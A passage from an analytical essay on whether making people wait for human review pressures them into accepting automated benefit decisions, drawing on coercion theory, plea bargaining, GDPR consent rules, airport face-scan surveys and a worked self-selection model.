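Another of Zimmerman's examples supports calling this coercion. An employer offers a pittance to someone destitute on an island and prevents anyone there from building a boat. The job is better than starving, but the employer is the reason nothing better is available. An office that could meet the legal limit but doesn't is in much the same position. Under Wertheimer's second condition, though, the office coerces only people who can't reasonably be expected to wait. Someone with savings who sits out the 30 days has a legal complaint but hasn't been coerced.

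The complaint here is that the claimant's choice is involuntary. The eviction office isn't coercing the claimant, because it neither set the rent nor lengthened the wait. Olsaretti (2009), in *The free market, force and choice*, distinguishes freedom from voluntariness with two examples. Daisy is free to leave her city, but she doesn't stay voluntarily, because it is surrounded by desert and she would die on the way. Wendy can't leave hers because of an electric fence, but she stays voluntarily, because she loves the city and would stay anyway.

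On Olsaretti's account, a choice is involuntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Acceptability is judged by an objective standard of well-being, so waiting for human review is unacceptable if the claimant would lose their home, but not if they just hate to wait. The claimant's reason for choosing also matters. Someone with a simple case who would have picked the automated decision anyway chooses it voluntarily, even if they face eviction in two weeks.

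de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical review of Olsaretti's book, remarks that in this scheme people can be forced without anyone forcing them. That sounds odd, but it describes the eviction well: the claimant is stuck, and the office has done nothing to bring it about.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) considers a person's whole range of options. Raz imagined a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She makes choices all day, but all of them are about staying alive, so she lacks the adequate range of options needed for an autonomous life. By that standard, the claimant's main problem is the rent, not the application form. An emergency loan would do more for their freedom than a better-designed choice between two boxes.

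Feinberg would probably have called the office's proposal a coercive offer. His main example is a millionaire who will pay for an operation to save a woman's child if she becomes his mistress. The millionaire gives her a new option and threatens nothing, yet she can't refuse. For Feinberg, an offer is coercive when the choice is between evils and one of them is intolerable, and the pressure grows with the gap between the two. The comparison with the office is strained in one respect, because a quick automated decision is hardly an evil for most people, though it is closer to one for someone who knows that the machine is likely to get their claim wrong.

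Feinberg measured the pressure to choose one option over another by the gap between how the person rates them. Suppose a claimant with a hard claim rates eviction at −15 and the machine's decision, with its risk of error, at −5. The gap is 10, and the claimant loses at least 5. If the office improves the machine until the claimant rates its decision at −1, the gap grows to 14. The pressure to choose the machine is then stronger, but the claimant who chooses it loses only 1. Feinberg, following Alan Fuchs, concluded that the size of the gap is often a misleading measure of how much coercion someone suffers overall. So if nearly everyone facing eviction takes the machine's decision, that doesn't show how badly the office is treating them, because they may be choosing between a disaster and something quite good.

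Joan McGregor went further than Feinberg in one way, by looking at power instead of baselines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, it can influence whether something terrible happens to them, and it takes advantage of this. The office meets the first two conditions, because the claimant cannot get the money elsewhere and the decision may determine whether they keep their home. Whether it meets the third depends on how it uses the claimant's need for a quick decision.

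The office could, for example, offer the one-day decision only to people who give up the right to appeal. If appeals correct half of the machine's wrongful refusals on hard claims, giving up that right costs someone with a hard claim £120 on average. A claimant facing eviction would probably sign anyway. This would be exploitation, because the office would be using the claimant's weak position to extract something that the quick decision doesn't require. Saving on caseworkers' wages isn't exploitation in itself, since the claimant gains time from the same arrangement.

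Whether an office is manipulating people also depends on more than the length of the wait. An office that quotes 30 days when most claims take 18 is manipulating people. So is one that knows how badly its machine handles irregular incomes but advertises only the overall error rates to get more people to use the machine. It is less clear whether ticking the automated box in advance is manipulation. The default had a larger effect than speed in the survey by Bambauer and Risch, but a default that people can see and change in a second may only save them time.

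### The argument that the office coerces people

The argument for coercion has four premises:

1. People are entitled to a human decision within a reasonable time.
2. The delay leaves those who refuse the machine worse off than that.
3. The office controls the delay.
4. Making people worse off than they are entitled to be, unless they accept something, is a threat.

If all four are true, the office is threatening everyone who would rather have a caseworker.

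Claimants are surely entitled to a competent and prompt decision, but they may not be entitled to one made by a person. Huq found no jurisdiction that had precisely defined a right to a human decision. An office that didn't have to offer caseworkers at all could argue that it can't wrong anyone by making them slow.

The best reply is that, even without a general right to a human, people with hard claims can argue that they need one to get a competent decision. The machine is more accurate than the caseworker on easy claims, so it gives those claimants everything they could reasonably demand, but it is much less accurate on hard claims. Statutes and promises can entitle claimants to more, and in the unlawful-wait office a statute already sets the time limit.

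A 30-day wait that was reasonable last year can become too long after the office buys a fast machine, though the office can also deny this. What counts as a reasonable wait depends partly on how other people have adapted to it. A landlord who knows that hardship claims take a month may allow a month. Once most tenants get an answer the next day, the landlord may become less patient, and the same 30 days will do more harm. Legislators may then have good reason to shorten the limit, although the office hasn't become any slower.

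The office may not control the delay, because there may be no caseworkers to hire or no money to pay them. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only people or groups can coerce, not circumstances. Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. The course handout on Nozick gives the example of an employer who says the factory will close if the union wins a vote. This is a warning if the employer would really prefer to close in that case and says so only to inform the workers. It is a threat if the employer would rather stay open but commits to closing to put workers off the union. An office that prints "30 days" because caseworkers take 30 days is likewise giving a useful warning.

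To tell whether a long wait for human review is deliberate pressure or the result of a real shortage, we can ask whether it would be just as long if the office had nothing to gain from people choosing the machine. Budget papers and staffing plans might show this. If the office cut caseworkers because it expected the wait to push people towards the machine, it can't use the shortage as an excuse. A shortage it didn't engineer is a better excuse, but often the complaint then just moves to whoever set the budget. Claimants are dealing with the state, and they needn't care much which department kept them waiting. If nobody intended the delay, though, it is more accurate to call it neglect than coercion.

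Patients who will die without an operation have no acceptable alternative, yet their consent is valid. It would be absurd for a surgeon to refuse to operate because such patients weren't choosing freely. Having no acceptable alternative therefore can't be enough to invalidate consent. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to stop the eviction office from using its machine.

The comparison with surgery is a weaker reply to the argument about threats, because the surgeon didn't cause the illness. Suppose a hospital owed a patient tablets that would cure the illness, but withheld them to get the patient to agree to surgery. The patient's signature on the consent form would not excuse the hospital. The office whose wait is unlawful is more like that hospital than like an ordinary surgeon.

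Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because some threats are too small to coerce anyone. Kiener gives the example of a threat to break someone's window unless they consent to something. The threat may be wrong, but it may not be serious enough to invalidate the consent, because the victim could refuse and demand compensation. An office that runs two days over its legal limit is making a threat of about that size to most people. The argument needs a fifth premise, that the wait would harm a claimant so much that nobody could reasonably expect them to accept it.

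With that premise added, the argument shows that the choice is coercive when an office could meet its legal time limit but doesn't, and the extra wait would seriously harm the claimant. It also shows coercion when an office deliberately slows its caseworkers down. It doesn't show that offering a choice between a slow human and a fast machine is always coercive.

### Can an extra option do harm?

Defenders of the added machine argue that everyone who could wait 30 days for a caseworker still can, and now they can also have a decision tomorrow. Feinberg pictures the millionaire's offer as a new stretch of railway track that lets the woman go everywhere she could go before, and to one more place. The best choice from a longer list can't be worse than the best choice from a shorter list within it. As Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* puts it, you needn't take the extra option if you don't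 want it, and you are better off if you do want it.

This argument is correct for most claimants, and it is strongest for the person facing eviction, who would lose their home if only a caseworker were available. With the machine, a valid claim has a 98% chance of succeeding in time if it is easy and 70% if it is hard, so removing the machine to protect this person's freedom would be cruel. Feinberg accepted the track argument but still called the millionaire's offer coercive, because he thought an offer could increase someone's freedom overall while forcing them into a particular choice.

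The argument assumes that adding an automated route leaves human review unchanged. If caseworkers leave when the office adds it and human review slows down, the office has made the existing option worse as well as providing a new one. Objecting to that slowdown is different from objecting to extra options in general. The more interesting objections apply even if human review is as fast as before.

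Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) showed that an option can hurt the person who has it. Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* gives the example of a union leader whose members won't approve a pay cut. Management may settle without one, because the leader can't offer it. If the members let the leader offer a cut, management may insist on it. The leader then has to choose between the cut and a strike, and may be worse off either way than without the power to offer a cut.

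Something similar could happen between a tenant and a landlord. While caseworkers make every decision, a tenant can truthfully say that the answer will come on the 14th and can't be sped up. Once a machine can give an answer by the next day, the landlord can tell the tenant to use it. If the tenant has a hard claim and would do better with a caseworker, having the machine available leaves the tenant worse off, even if they never use it.

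Gerald Dworkin, in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), extended the point to other kinds of pressure. A night cashier in a shop is safer if he can't open the safe, because robbers have less reason to come. This is true even if he would never misuse the combination, since robbers can expect a sensible cashier to hand over the money when threatened. A claimant with an impatient creditor or a controlling partner might also be safer if no quick payment were available.

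Velleman added that once an offer is made, a person can no longer keep the old situation by default. If you invite someone to dinner, they can come or decline, but they can no longer be absent without having declined. Other people may then hold them responsible for staying away and expect a reason. Similarly, once a faster automated decision is available, a claimant who waits 30 days for a caseworker has chosen to wait, and a landlord, or even a caseworker, may wonder why. Complaints about slow caseworkers may also lose some force, because the office can answer that nobody had to use a caseworker.

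Velleman writes about whether to offer people the option of dying, where the pressures are far greater than anything in a benefits office, so the comparison has limits. The example of the tenant and the landlord is also invented, and shows only that the harm is possible.

 

Better information wouldn't remove these harms, because they can fall on people who choose correctly. As Velleman points out, asking people first whether they want the option wouldn't always help either, since a landlord can press a tenant to say yes to that too. How common such pressure is remains an empirical question, but it would have to be very common to outweigh the gain to hundreds of people with easy claims.

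### Plea bargaining

Criminal courts have long offered a quick route and a slow one. A defendant can plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence, or insist on a trial and risk a heavier one. Suppose the prosecutor offers one year for a plea, while a conviction at trial would bring ten. Even if the chance of conviction is 20%, the average sentence from going to trial is two years, so an innocent person might sensibly plead guilty.

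The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis compared plea bargaining to a robbery. *The Question of Voluntariness in the Plea Bargaining Controversy* explains that both the robber's victim and the defendant must choose between a smaller, more certain loss and a larger, less certain one. Kipnis concluded that such pleas are involuntary and that courts should not recognise them. Wertheimer replied that duress also has a moral test, which the prosecutor's proposal isn't wrongful enough to meet. *Freedom, Morality, Plea Bargaining and Supreme Court* applies two similar tests, one for how much pressure the defendant is under and one for what the other side has done.

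Brunk argues in *The Problem of Voluntariness and Coercion in the Negotiated Plea* that a negotiated plea isn't involuntary by nature, but that many of the conditions that commonly surround plea bargaining can make it so. The same seems true of the choice at the hardship office. A difference in speed doesn't make that choice unfree, but an unlawful wait or a forced waiver of appeal can.

Simple Justice's *Bail and Plea Don't Mix* (2009) reports an appeal in which the trial judge had threatened to raise bail or jail the defendant at once unless he pleaded guilty. The appeals court held that a plea made under such a threat was not "a free choice among legitimate alternatives". A defendant who goes to trial must accept the ordinary risks of a trial, but immediate jail wasn't one of them. By the same reasoning, people who want a caseworker must accept a fair place in the queue and the time it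 takes to read the file and check the facts, but not a delay that the office adds to discourage them.

However, "legitimate" has to mean more than "lawful". The US Supreme Court has largely asked whether the law permits what the prosecutor threatens, which lets legislators increase the pressure by writing harsher sentences. If legislators raised the limit for hardship decisions from 15 days to 40, the wait at the office that now breaks the limit would become lawful, but its claimants would be no freer. A time limit is good evidence of what people are owed, but someone still has to judge whether the limit is reasonable.

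The comparison with plea bargaining has limits. Defendants who plead guilty give up their trial and accept a conviction, while most people with valid claims who use the machine get their money. The office also doesn't pay people less for asking for a caseworker, which would be the closest equivalent to a heavier sentence after trial. A plea is quick and safe, whereas the machine is quick but risky for a hard claim, so a cautious claimant who can wait will tend to choose the caseworker.

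In these respects the office puts people under less pressure than a prosecutor does. But defendants usually have a lawyer, and a judge who is supposed to check that the plea is voluntary, while claimants generally have only the form. *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* describes it as a fundamental principle of law that a waiver of a right is valid only if it is voluntary. Where claimants have a right to a human decision, ticking the automated box waives it, and usually nobody checks why they ticked it.

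*Plea Bargaining: A Critic's Rejoinder* distinguishes the claim that courts shouldn't honour a coerced plea from the claim that officials act wrongly in coercing it. In the eviction office, the officials have done nothing wrong, but it would still be unfair to hold the claimant to the machine's mistake. Olsaretti, quoted in the Diversity Reading List's *The Will*, argues that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their choices only if those choices were voluntary. The office can therefore use the machine for someone facing eviction and pay at once if the claim is approved. If the machine wrongly rejects the claim, the office can't refuse to review it on the ground that the claimant chose the machine.

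## Consent when refusing means waiting

The GDPR's test for consent is stricter than most tests for coercion, because an organisation can fail it without threatening anyone. People must be able to refuse without being worse off, which is hard to ensure if refusing means waiting a month.

An organisation needs a legal ground to process personal data, and consent is one of six. Consent can also make an otherwise prohibited automated decision lawful. An office acting under a statute that authorises automated decisions doesn't need consent, so the test for valid consent doesn't apply to it directly.

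Article 7 of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that a person consented. It also lets people withdraw their consent at any time, but withdrawing doesn't undo what the organisation has already lawfully done. If the automated decision takes a day, a claimant has a day to withdraw, and after that will probably have to appeal.

The most important conditions are in the GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles. Under Recital 42, consent isn't free if people have no genuine choice or can't refuse or withdraw without detriment (harm or disadvantage). Under Recital 43, consent is also a poor legal ground where one side has much more power than the other, especially if the organisation is a public authority.

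### What counts as detriment

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national regulators, publishes the main guidance on these rules. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) includes extra costs, intimidation and a worse service among its examples of detriment. For instance, if an app works less well after a user stops it from tracking their movements, and it never needed that data to work, the user's consent was invalid from the start. The EDPB (2026) kept the same test in a later summary, which says consent is invalid if people "endure negative consequences" for refusing.

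Employers can rely on consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences. Suppose job applicants can ask for a person to read their application, but this takes a month and the employer will fill the post in two weeks. Anyone who refuses automated review loses the chance of the job, so the employer can't rely on applicants' consent.

Public offices face a similar obstacle, though the EDPB allows some exceptions. A town can ask residents for their email addresses to send them news about roadworks, because those who refuse can read the same news on its website. A hardship payment matters much more, and claimants can't get it anywhere else.

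The GDPR also presumes that consent isn't free if people can get a service only by agreeing to data processing that the service doesn't need. An office with caseworkers can hardly argue that it needs the machine, since its own staff can decide the same claims. It can argue that people who refuse the machine still get a decision, but the EDPB accepts that argument only if the same organisation offers both versions and they are "genuinely equivalent". Even if both pay the same £800, they are not equivalent for someone whose rent is due on Friday if one pays 29 days later.

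### The opinion on airport face recognition

France's regulator asked the EDPB about airports that use facial recognition to move passengers more quickly through security, bag drop, boarding and lounges. Paragraph 15 of the EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) requires that passengers be able to refuse without detriment, "such as significantly longer delays", and rules out incentives and additional advantages for those who agree.

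The EDPB made these remarks in general terms and did not rule on any particular airport. The French regulator assumed that airports would rely on passengers' consent, but it asked only about how airports store and protect the data. The EDPB found that two storage methods could comply, because passengers keep either their own face data or the key to it, and that two others could not. It did not examine whether anyone's consent was valid, so it did not have to decide whether a particular wait was too long.

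Airports are also only partly comparable to benefits offices. A face scan confirms someone's identity but doesn't assess a claim, and the law protects biometric data more strictly than most other data. But passengers face a similar choice between a quick machine and a slower person.

Cameras must not scan people who haven't agreed, so the EDPB suggests separate lanes. This safeguard could make people who refuse wait longer unless the airport puts extra staff on their lane, because under the queue formula a small queue is slower than a large one even if its staff are no busier.

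### How long is too long?

Taken literally, the ban on advantages means that consent can never be the basis for a faster automated decision, because a shorter wait is an advantage. To rely on consent, the hardship office would have to cut the wait for a caseworker's decision from 30 days to one, or hold back the machine's answers for 29 days, which would help nobody.

The EDPB probably doesn't mean this. It supports the ban by citing its own guidelines, where it says the GDPR doesn't rule out all incentives. Two examples in those guidelines come close to a fast lane. In one, a landowner who needs permits from two public bodies can let them merge her files so that she doesn't have to deal with each separately. In the other, a fashion magazine lets readers buy new make-up before its launch if they join a mailing list. The EDPB considers both choices free because the permit applications go ahead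 even if the landowner refuses, and the make-up will soon be on sale to everyone.

In both examples, the baseline is the service people would have had if nobody had asked for their consent. By that baseline, the added-machine office passes, because its caseworkers are no slower than before. The longer-wait office has added 20 days and probably fails. But "significantly longer delays" could also mean longer than the wait for people who agree. In that case the gap is 29 days in both offices, and both probably fail. The EDPB has not said which comparison it meant.

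If only significant delays count, someone also has to define how long a significant delay is. A ratio wouldn't work, because a one-minute airport gate and a 30-minute desk differ by the same factor as the machine and the caseworker, yet most passengers can spare the extra 29 minutes unless boarding closes in 20 minutes. A fixed number of days wouldn't work much better, because the same wait costs some claimants far more than others. If a loss of £50 counted as significant, a 29-day wait would be a detriment to anyone who loses more than about £1.72 a day.

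The organisation has to show that people could refuse without detriment. A hardship fund will find this hard, because its own eligibility rules limit payments to people who are short of money, and a month's wait is likely to hurt many of them.

Consent might therefore be valid for a claimant who can borrow from family but invalid for one facing eviction, even though the second has the most to gain from a quick decision. The office can still automate the second claimant's decision, but it needs a legal ground other than the ticked box, such as a statute with its own safeguards.

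### When refusing costs money

Regulators have said much more about refusals that cost money. Under "consent or pay", people can use a website if they agree to tracking for advertising or pay a fee. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that platforms must offer an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", to people who refuse. The ruling seems more lenient than the EDPB's guidelines, in which a bank can't get valid consent to share customers' payment details for marketing if it charges higher fees to those who refuse.

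The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) covers only large online platforms. It concludes that offering only a choice between consenting and paying will usually not produce valid consent. Platforms may charge a fee, but not one so high that it stops people from choosing freely. The EDPB also advises them to consider offering a free third version without advertising based on people's behaviour.

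People who neither consent nor pay can suffer detriment by losing access to friends, job openings or news about their children's activities. The EDPB thinks this loss can be worse if people already depended on the platform when it introduced the choice. The same reasoning counts against the office with the longer wait, because it slowed its caseworkers after people had come to rely on them.

Later decisions have mostly gone against such schemes. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, for offering only these two choices. In August 2025 an Austrian federal court ruled against the version used by the newspaper *Der Standard*, because readers had to accept every use of their data at once.

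In a more recent opinion, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, thinks that data can be a payment. According to the court's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), she thinks Facebook can't call itself free if users pay with their data. Her opinion concerns consumer law, not valid consent, and the judges have yet to rule.

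Under her test, something other than money can be a payment if it has economic value and a definite link to what the consumer gets. Waiting would probably not qualify. A claimant who waits 29 days at £8 a day loses £232, but the office doesn't receive it. The office only saves whatever it would have spent on more caseworkers.

For the claimant, though, the wait can be as much of a burden as a fee. If the office charged £232 for a caseworker's decision, people would object that it was pricing poor claimants out of human review. The wait costs this claimant just as much, but the form shows only the number of days. A fee would also be easier to correct, because the office could waive or refund it.

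Unlike a fee, a delay can be justified by the time careful work takes. In consent-or-pay cases, the EDPB accepts that an alternative can be equivalent if it differs only in ways that are unavoidable when the platform can't use the data. By the same reasoning, human review could take longer than the automated decision, but only by as long as a caseworker needs to read the file and check the facts.

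The time needed to review a file would not justify a 30-day wait. In a simple queueing model, a file in an office that is busy 90% of the time spends 90% of its time waiting for someone to pick it up, so about 27 of the 30 days would be spent waiting and three on the review. The office could defend the three days as unavoidable, but the other 27 depend largely on how many caseworkers it employs.

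*Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) found that when news sites let visitors pay to avoid tracking, most consented to tracking and only a few paid. The privacy group noyb, which brings legal cases against these schemes, has cited a consent rate of 99.9%. Some people who consent may not mind being tracked, but others may mind, just not enough to buy a subscription.

### Small obstacles to refusing

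Much smaller obstacles also affect what people agree to. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), a study of cookie banners, Nouwens and colleagues tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. With so few participants, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, found a similar pattern in a later field experiment that showed people randomly chosen banner designs. When the design didn't favour any option, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When some options took extra clicks to reach, people shifted towards the easier ones.

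In the 2020 experiment, an extra click changed more people's choices than speed did in the survey by Bambauer and Risch, where making the algorithm faster raised the share of people who chose it by 9 points. An extra click takes only a second or two, so the lost time is unlikely to explain most of the effect. People may not have looked for an option they couldn't see, or may not have cared enough about cookies to try.

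A claimant with £800 at stake will probably search harder for a hidden caseworker option, so hiding it might have a smaller effect, but it would still add to the pressure from the wait. The EDPB notes a similar imbalance on platforms, where people can often consent with a single action but may have to go through a longer payment process to refuse.

People may also agree because refusing is awkward. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns asked 103 people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them to a researcher, who would search the phones while their owners waited in another room. All but three agreed. Most people in a separate group, who only imagined the request, thought a reasonable person would refuse. The people who were asked also felt less free to refuse than those who imagined it expected to feel.

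In a second experiment, the researcher told people they had the right to refuse. This did not significantly reduce the number who complied or make them feel freer to say no. Telling claimants they can have a caseworker is still worthwhile, because some won't know. But it may do little for people who already know and feel uncomfortable asking.

Officials who design forms and judges who later decide whether someone consented may underestimate how hard it was to refuse, because they are in much the same position as the people who only imagined the request. However, neither experiment involved a delay, and an online form puts less social pressure on people than a researcher standing in front of them. An airport checkpoint is closer to the experiments, since passengers face an officer while others queue behind them. The EDPB suggests designing airport systems so that one passenger's refusal doesn't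 hold up the others, which would remove some of that pressure.

### Face scans at American airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses facial recognition to compare travellers with their identity documents, but travellers can ask an officer to check their identity instead. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analyses 420 survey responses from travellers about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Buolamwini, Raman and Dean collected the responses for the Algorithmic Justice League, which wants the TSA to halt the scans.

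Of these travellers, 99% said no officer had told them they could opt out, and 55.5% had not seen a sign about it. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded. Another 174 did not ask.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know they could opt out | 83 | 47.7% |
| Officers scanned them before they had a chance | 48 | 27.6% |
| Felt uncomfortable asking, or feared the consequences | 35 | 20.1% |
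| Answered "No" without giving one of these reasons | 8 | 4.6% |

Counting opt-out requests would have classed all 174 people as content with the scan. By their own account, at most eight were content, and even a plain "No" shows only that the person didn't ask to opt out.

Thirty travellers mentioned time pressure, such as a long line or the fear of missing a flight, and some of them would have preferred to opt out. Another 27 described extra manual screening after they opted out, which in one case contributed to a missed flight. But opting out can also be quick. When one traveller in Las Vegas asked to opt out, the officer checked their licence and let them through.

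These percentages don't describe American travellers in general. The Algorithmic Justice League advertised the survey on its website, on social media and in newsletters, as part of a campaign that told people they could refuse. Well over half of the respondents asked to opt out, which is surely far more than in an ordinary airport queue. People with a bad experience also had more reason to respond. The survey is good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how common they are.

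The TSA says that the photo is optional and that officers should treat people who decline it with respect. Under its policy, which Buolamwini and colleagues quote, declining "will not take longer" and travellers who do so won't lose their place in line. The agency relies mainly on signs to inform people, so the lack of a spoken notice doesn't in itself break the policy. Extra screening that makes someone late is harder to reconcile with the policy.

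The legal scholar McKenly Redmon argues that opting out may not be truly voluntary if travellers hear that it will delay them, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*. The warning can discourage them from opting out even if it is false. In HuffPost's *Why You Can (And Should) Opt Out Of TSA Facial Recognition*, Senator Jeff Merkley says he was told that declining would cause a significant delay. He declined anyway and faced no apparent delay.

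A less confident traveller might have accepted the scan to avoid a wait that didn't exist. The GDPR doesn't govern American checkpoints. In Europe, though, a false warning could invalidate consent even if refusing took no extra time, because the EDPB lists deception as a form of detriment. To judge whether people can refuse freely, a regulator would need to know how long they wait and how long staff tell them they will wait.

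### What a high acceptance rate shows

If 90% of the hardship office's claimants tick the automated box, the office can't conclude that 90% want a machine to decide. Some may have ticked it because they couldn't wait, and others because they didn't notice the caseworker option or felt awkward about asking for special treatment. The 90% figure counts them together with people who would have chosen the machine anyway.

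In the survey by Bambauer and Risch, about one in six of those who chose the faster algorithm did so because of its speed, assuming that the extra speed put nobody off. The hardship office could measure how much the wait affects its own claimants' choices by offering a randomly chosen group a caseworker within a day. If 60% of that group chose the machine, compared with 90% of everyone else, about a third of the machine's usual users would be choosing it because of the wait.

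That still wouldn't mean a third of them had no real choice. Some could have managed for a month but preferred to have the money sooner, which is a good reason to choose the machine. To identify the others, the office would have to find out how waiting would have affected them, for example by asking when their rent was due and whether they had any savings. Asking people afterwards whether they were happy with their choice would be less useful, because their answers would probably depend on whether the machine had approved their claim.

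A high acceptance rate is much better evidence of willingness if refusing is easy. If both options were on the same page and took about the same time, and 90% of claimants still chose the machine, most of them probably wanted it. Otherwise, the rate can rise because the alternative has got worse. If 70% of claimants choose the machine when caseworkers take 10 days, and 90% choose it when caseworkers take 30, a manager who sees only the two percentages might think the machine has become more popular.

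## Who chooses the human and who takes the machine

An office may know that 90% of its claimants chose the machine without knowing what kinds of claims they had. This matters because caseworkers prevent many errors on hard claims but make a few extra ones on easy claims. When people choose their own route, the two groups end up different, which researchers call self-selection. There are two plausible predictions about how they will differ.

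The optimistic prediction is that people will sort themselves by need. Those with hard claims gain the most from a caseworker, so they will be the ones who wait for one. The office then wouldn't have to work out which claims are hard.

The pessimistic prediction is that the choice will depend on people's means. People need money to wait for a human and information to know that the wait is worthwhile. Those whose claims are hard for the machine to assess may lack both. Casual workers, for example, have irregular incomes, which make their claims harder to assess, and they are less likely to have savings. Someone whose documents contradict each other may not know it.

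### Seventy people who can't wait

Suppose that all 100 people with hard claims at the hardship office know their claims are hard. Of these, 70 lose £8 for each day they wait. A 29-day wait costs them more than the £200 that a caseworker's review is worth, so they take the machine's decision. The other 30 lose £2 a day and wait for a caseworker. Another 45 people have easy claims but choose a caseworker because they distrust the machine.

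| Claimants | Number | Route | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard claim, waiting costs £8 a day | 70 | Machine | 30% | 21 |
| Hard claim, waiting costs £2 a day | 30 | Caseworker | 5% | 1.5 |
| Easy claim, distrusts the machine | 45 | Caseworker | 5% | 2.25 |
| Easy claim, everyone else | 855 | Machine | 2% | 17.1 |
| All | 1,000 | | | About 42 |

If caseworkers decided every hard claim and the machine decided every easy one, the office would make 5 errors on hard claims and 18 on easy ones, or 23 in total. If the machine decided every claim, the office would make 48 errors. Perfect sorting would therefore prevent 25 errors, and letting people choose prevents about 6 of those.

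Nearly all of the shortfall comes from people who can't wait for a caseworker. Moving a hard claim from the machine to a caseworker prevents 0.25 errors on average, while moving an easy one adds 0.03. The 70 claimants who can't wait therefore account for 17.5 errors. The 45 distrustful claimants add only about 1.4, so a campaign to build trust in the machine would hardly change the total.

Of the 100 people with hard claims, the 70 who can't wait for human review are six times as likely as the other 30 to get a wrong decision.

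The machine handles 70% of the hard claims. A manager who looked only at the caseworkers' files would get a much more favorable picture, because hard claims make up 40% of those files (30 out of 75) but only 10% of all claims, which suggests that people are sorting themselves by need. To find out which prediction is right, we need to know where all the hard claims went.

Comparing error rates would mislead the manager too. The caseworkers prevent about 6 errors that the machine would have made, because so many of their claims are hard. But they look slightly worse than the machine, since they get 5% of their 75 claims wrong and it gets about 4.1% of its 925 wrong.

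Besides money, another obstacle is that people may not know whether their claim is hard. If nobody knew, and 5% of people chose a caseworker out of distrust, only about 5 hard claims would reach one. The office would then make about 48 errors, the same as if it had offered no choice. Offering the choice improves accuracy only if the people who ask for a caseworker are more likely than average to have a hard claim.

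A shorter wait would help people who know their claims are hard. If each day of waiting costs them £8, choosing a caseworker becomes worthwhile once the delay gap falls below 25 days, so a modest cut from 29 could in theory bring all 70 of them to the caseworkers. In practice, they wouldn't all switch at once because the cost of waiting varies from person to person. If they did, the caseworkers would have 145 claims instead of 75, and the wait would grow again unless the office hired more staff.

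### A choice of interviewer

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment at a recruitment firm in the Philippines that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs between March and June 2025. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who made a choice, 78% took the AI. The share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among in-person applicants.

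However, human recruiters made every hiring decision. They reviewed each interview along with the applicant's scores on a standardised test, and the AI told applicants at the start that a human would decide. Applicants were therefore choosing only who would interview them. Someone who is happy to talk to a machine for 15 minutes may still object to a machine deciding whether to reject them.

Jabarian and Henkel think convenience may be a major reason so many applicants chose the AI, which could interview them whenever they liked, even straight after the invitation. The way the firm offered the choice may also have helped, because the AI phoned applicants who hadn't chosen within a certain time, explained how it worked and asked them to decide.

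Anyone who chose the AI to get a faster answer probably made a mistake. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with a human. But going from interview to offer took 6.69 days after an AI interview and only 2.58 days after a human one, because recruiters had to catch up on interviews they hadn't conducted. The firm assigned these applicants to an interviewer, but applicants who chose the AI themselves joined the same review queue. An office that advertises an instant machine interview should also say how long the decision takes.

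People who chose the AI scored slightly lower on both tests. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the language test, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human, and 47.5 out of 100 on the analytical test, compared with 49.8. The interview could affect who stays on to take the tests, so these differences don't prove that weaker applicants prefer the AI. Jabarian and Henkel therefore compared people who chose an interviewer with people given the same kind of interviewer at random, a comparison they planned in their preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025). The pattern was similar but weaker, and three of the four differences were no longer statistically significant after they added controls.

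This only weakly suggests sorting by means. Applicants with low test scores aren't necessarily hard cases, since a weak applicant can be very easy to judge, and choosing a human didn't require anyone to go a month without money. The weaker applicants may also have chosen well. Among applicants the firm assigned at random, 9.7% of the AI group got an offer, compared with 8.7% of the human group.

The experiment is better evidence that people take the convenient option even when they have doubts about it. Among applicants who answered a survey, 65% of those who expected AI to harm them at work still chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them. A benefits office shouldn't assume that people who distrust its machine will avoid it.

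Applicants can also leave, and the 78% excludes those who already had. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that a human would.

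*Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, reports an even larger effect in a trial with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate cut the share who continued their application by about 53%. The best-qualified applicants and women were the most likely to drop out. Some may have disliked talking to a camera more than they disliked the AI, but the pattern fits sorting by means, because well-qualified people can most easily find a job elsewhere, whereas hardship claimants who dislike both routes cannot apply elsewhere.

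### What the choice gives away

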